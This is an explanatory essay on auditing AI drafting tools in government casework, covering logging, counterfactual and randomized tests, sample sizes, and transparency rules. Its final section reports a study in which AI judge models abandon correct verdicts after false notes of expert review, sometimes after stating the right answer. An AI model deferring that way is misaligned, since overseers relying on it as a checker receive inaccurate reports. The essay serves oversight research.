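| Model version and settings, such as temperature | Match a jump in outcomes to the day a vendor replaced the model |
| System prompt, with the date of every change | See whether an instruction moved the outcomes |
| Documents and past cases given to the tool | Check whether the tool ever received the childminder's letter |
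| Every summary and draft, including refusals and repeated runs | Separate what the model proposed from what the officer decided |
| The officer's edits | See whether officers change outcomes or only wording |
| Time spent, and source documents opened | Find decisions that nobody had time to check |
| The outcome as data, such as "refused, eight weeks" | Calculate averages without rereading every letter |

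An agency has to store the model's first draft, because drafts vary between runs and vendors withdraw old models. Once OpenAI retires the Home Office's model, an auditor won't be able to rerun the tool, even with the prompt and the version number.

An officer who dislikes one draft can ask the tool for another. If successive drafts give three weeks, then five, then eight, and the file contains only the last, the officer will appear to have simply accepted the tool's answer.

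Activity logs are weak evidence that an officer read a document, because they show only that it was open on the screen. An officer who knows that auditors count opened documents can open them all without reading any. Managers could also use the timings to push staff to work faster, so it would be sensible to let only auditors see them. Stored drafts are another copy of sensitive material, which is a reason to delete them once nobody can challenge the decision. If an officer pastes a file into a public chatbot, the agency's log won't record it.

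### Running old cases again

The cheapest audit is a counterfactual test on closed cases, like the one Rickman did with care records. An agency could put two versions of 500 old claims through its tool, changing only the claimant's sex or the reason for resigning, and compare the proposed penalties. Each version needs several runs because drafts also vary by chance.

This test isolates the tool's response to one detail more cleanly than any study of real decisions can. But it can find only the effects that somebody thought to look for, and it examines only the draft. If drafts give mothers an extra week and officers always remove it, the test will show a bias that never affected a claimant.

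### Giving the tool to some officers first

An agency can measure how the tool affects decisions by assigning it at random and comparing the outcomes. Wang and Baiocchi show that giving every officer drafts for a random half of their cases produces misleading results when officers change their habits, even though it ensures that strict and lenient officers count equally on both sides.

Suppose officers imposed five weeks on average before they had the tool. They now impose seven when they see a draft. When they don't, they impose six, because they have become used to the tool's figures. Comparing current cases with and without a draft shows a shift of one week, although the real shift is two.

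If the tool is assigned to some officers rather than to some cases, the officers without it keep their old habits. The tool can still draft a decision for each of their cases and store it unseen, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The auditor then knows what the tool would have proposed in every case, and can compare the two groups to see how far the officers who use it have moved toward its proposals.

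A busy agency may find the trial's conditions hard to meet. The model has to stay the same throughout, and officers must not influence each other's decisions. If officers who see the drafts tell colleagues that eight weeks is now normal, the drafts influence the comparison group too. The formal analysis covers tools that recommend a single yes-or-no decision, though Wang and Baiocchi expect the same problems with language models.

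Most agencies already introduce software office by office, for reasons that have nothing to do with claimants. Choosing the order at random treats nobody worse than this, though some people will object that chance should not determine how the state handles a claim. It also lets the agency find out whether the tool is doing harm before every office has it.

### Counting edits

Agencies can count edits every day at almost no cost, but the number of words changed doesn't show whether the outcome changed. Polishing three paragraphs might alter 200 words and leave a penalty the same, whereas changing "eight weeks" to "four weeks" halves it with one word. Agencies should therefore count changed outcomes separately from changed wording.

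Even then, the rate is most useful for flagging changes that need review. If officers changed 12 percent of outcomes in May and 3 percent in June, after an update, somebody has to look at the cases to find out why the rate fell.

### Deciding a sample again without the draft

In a blind re-decision, officers receive the source record of a closed case, without the draft or the original outcome, and decide it from scratch. Ordinary quality review checks only whether a decision is acceptable, so it would pass both five weeks and eight and miss the shift between them.

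Suppose officers decide 400 closed claims again. They grant 52 that the first officers refused and refuse 28 that the first officers granted. Some disagreement is normal when the law leaves a choice, so the imbalance is stronger evidence than the total of 80 differences. If drafts had no effect, the differences should run about equally in both directions, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries (McNemar's test gives (52 − 28)² / 80 = 7.2). The first officers granted 24 fewer claims, or 6 percent of the sample.

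The agency should also re-decide some claims that officers originally handled without drafts. People may be more generous when nothing depends on their answer, and the second sample would show how much of the gap comes from that generosity.

Blind re-decision cannot recover evidence that nobody collected. If the officer never called the packer's colleague because the summary left him out, the record will not contain his testimony. The new officers also need judgment that the tool has not already influenced. In the asylum system, most officers may within a few years never have decided a claim without the tools, because turnover is high. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2 percent, and that those who left had typically stayed about 11 months.

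High turnover also makes a simple comparison of outcomes before and after a launch unreliable, since new staff could have caused any change. The measure of quality may change too. In February 2026 Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had delayed its 2024/25 data on decision quality while it reviewed the method and thresholds. If the method changes, the department will have to rescore older decisions before anyone can compare quality before and after the tools arrived.

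### How many decisions it takes

Small samples miss large shifts. Auditors usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change, which statisticians call power. If the share of claims granted falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the power.

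| Fall in the share of claims granted | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 49% | 39,200 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. In an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year, a two-percentage-point fall in the approval rate means 2,000 more refusals, and an auditor would need almost 20,000 decisions to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

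The Home Office's pilot of its interview summarizer logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If about half the claims succeed, the smallest change it could reliably detect was

2.80 × √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/334 + 1/95)] = 0.163,

or about 16 points. If both groups had granted exactly half their claims, the true effect could still have been a fall of 11 points. The pilot of the policy search tool, with 270 and 214 cases, could have detected a change of about 13 points.

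The Home Office reported no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the summarizer pilot. If that nationality made up a fifth of the cases, the pilot compared about 67 claims with 19 and could have detected only a difference of about 36 percentage points or more. Norris said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the method. The method may have been reasonable for measuring minutes saved, which was one of the pilot's main purposes, but the pilot offers almost no evidence that the summarizer does not change outcomes.

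These figures are also optimistic because they treat every decision as independent. Decisions by one officer resemble each other, so 50 cases from one person say less than one case from each of 50 people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of decisions per officer and *ρ* measures how alike an officer's decisions are. If *ρ* is 0.05 and each officer decides 50 cases, detecting a five-point fall takes about 5,400 decisions by 108 officers in each group. With ten cases each, it takes about 2,260 decisions, though from 227 officers. The summarizer pilot had only 15 comparison officers in each phase. If the same 15 served in both and *ρ* was again 0.05, its limit rises from 16 points to about 18.

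Penalties are easier to audit than refusals because a penalty's length in weeks contains more information than a yes or no. If penalties have a spread of three weeks, about 140 decisions in each group are enough to detect a rise of one week, before allowing for clustering. A benefits agency could detect a shift like the packer's within months if it records the length of each penalty as data.

Checking the tool's text takes even fewer cases. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share it covers. Critics point out that the Home Office checked only 203 summaries after the launch, about 0.3 percent of the total. If chosen at random, though, 203 summaries would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether officers had received 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The sample is far too small to compare failure rates between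 nationalities. The published results are also incomplete, since Illingworth reports that 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for.

### What the law makes agencies record

Britain, Canada and the United States each have rules that expose part of this process. The table covers what each rule expressly demands.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Public entry for each tool? | First draft kept? | Results monitored? |
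|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Central government | Yes | No | No |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Yes, an impact assessment | No | Yes |
| US rules on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Yes, in an inventory | No | Yes |
| California's SB 524 | Police agencies in the state | No | Yes | No |

None of them covers Nevada's unemployment appeals.

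The British standard, which is government policy rather than statute, requires a published record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers pilots too. One of its examples, a tool that summarizes text from the public for people who then make decisions, closely resembles the interview summarizer. The policy exempts an individual civil servant who uses Copilot to summarize a meeting.

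Neither asylum tool was on the register in October 2026, according to Open Rights Group. Illingworth found that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all registered their summarizing tools. The Home Office says that development began before the standard became mandatory and that it is completing the records "retrospectively." This is a weak excuse, because the policy applies to tools in use regardless of when development began.

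*Designing transparency for government AI* says that by the end of 2025 the government had published records for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This claim does not cover tools that departments left out, and they face little pressure to add them. A department seeking approval for certain high-risk spending must explain how it meets the standard, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not mean automatic rejection.

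A register entry might not include the system prompt. The Home Office refused to release the summarizer's prompt, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. The barristers advising Open Rights Group found this concern hard to understand. Even if the concern is sound, the department could show the prompt in confidence to an inspector, who could check whether it contains an instruction to leave out medical detail.

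Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so it applies to a drafting tool even if an official signs the decision. Before launching a system, a department must publish an assessment that grades its likely impact, and higher grades require stricter safeguards. After launch, the department must monitor outcomes for unintended effects. It must also keep the right to test a supplier's software for an audit or a court case. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 24, 2026 to bring older systems into line. An auditor could use the directive to demand outcome data, but it does not specifically require anyone to save the model's first draft.

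The American rules come from a White House budget office memo of April 2025, M-25-21. The memo classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects, whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to set up testing, impact assessments, monitoring and a route to human review, and must stop using a tool that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* describes this as firmer than the British approach. But agencies can avoid the requirements through the memo's exceptions for limited pilots, or by arguing that the principal basis was the officer's own reading of the file. That argument could be tested with logs of the documents officers open, but the memo does not require agencies to keep them.

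SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, is the only one of the four that requires agencies to keep what the model wrote. When California police use AI for a report, the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, and must record who used the tool and which footage the tool drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm the facts. By contrast, EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One did not save its original drafts.

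A defense lawyer who has both the tool's draft and the final report can see whether an officer deleted a sentence or left in one that the tool invented. A researcher could count how often officers change the draft's account of who started a fight. But the law does not require a record of the system prompt, and drafts alone cannot show what officers would have written without the tool. A benefits agency could adopt the same rule at little expense, since text takes up almost no storage.

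### Who can look

Auditors general, such as Britain's National Audit Office, are best placed to find a shift in decisions. They can obtain records from a whole agency and employ people who can analyze them. They usually avoid judging whether a policy is wise, but they can check whether penalties have risen since a tool was introduced, because that is a question of fact. Ombudsmen mostly start from complaints, and people cannot complain about an average they have never seen. Some ombudsmen can open an inquiry on their own initiative, which suits this problem better.

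Inspectors can read files and question staff. The barristers wanted the chief inspector of borders and immigration to examine the asylum tools, but the inspectorate has yet to say whether it will, according to Bot Mutiny. Illingworth reports that the Home Office has ruled out an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration." But early deployment is a good time for an audit, because some officers still remember how they decided without the tools.

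Courts have the strongest powers to compel disclosure, but they use those powers in individual cases, so a judge could do much more if someone else had already carried out an audit.

### Fixed rules and complete logs

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes building the records into the drafting tool. The system packages each policy as a numbered version that fixes which sources the model may search, what evidence it needs, which outcomes it may choose and when a person must review the case. It logs the evidence, the version and the time. If the policy changes, an auditor can see which version governed an old decision and run the case through the new one.

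A test of this idea used 600 tasks based on short sample policies, a small Gemma 4 model, and answers set by one expert. The version with complete logs chose the right answer 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for an ordinary model with a search tool. Complete logs therefore don't ensure correct decisions, since almost half of the decisions recorded in this test were wrong.

Adding fixed rules that could override the model raised accuracy to 61.2 percent. The rules changed 401 answers: they corrected 181, made 137 correct answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 83 cases. The gain came from tasks about conflicting policies, where the right answer was always to ask for human review. On the other tasks, the rules cut accuracy from 58.2 to 48.2 percent. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that fixed rules should be used only where a policy is explicit.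 That would allow them for the packer's 28-day deadline but not for "good cause."

### Asking a second model to check

A second model could compare every summary with its transcript, whereas specialists checked only 203. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 summaries omit something important. If the model catches 70 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, a person would have to review 1,800 summaries, and 1,400 of them would have a real omission. The model would miss the other 600, but few agencies could afford to pay people to check all 10,000.

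However, a checker can defer to earlier opinions just as an officer can. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as moving a database. The models could inspect the results themselves. When the researchers added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, a model reversed up to 40 percent of its correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work reversed about one in ten.

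In 67 to 75 percent of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in the test found and stated the right answer, then followed the note instead. More investigation did not prevent this, as they reversed themselves more often in the cases they examined longest. Simple countermeasures reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and they also made the judges ignore some correct notes.

These were software tasks with a provable answer, so an agency would have to repeat the test on its own files. But casework is full of notes like "approved by senior officer", and seeing one on the packer's refusal could bias the checker towards accepting it. The agency should give the checker only the transcript and the summary, and ask it to list the missing facts. It should also include some summaries with known omissions, to measure how many the checker finds.
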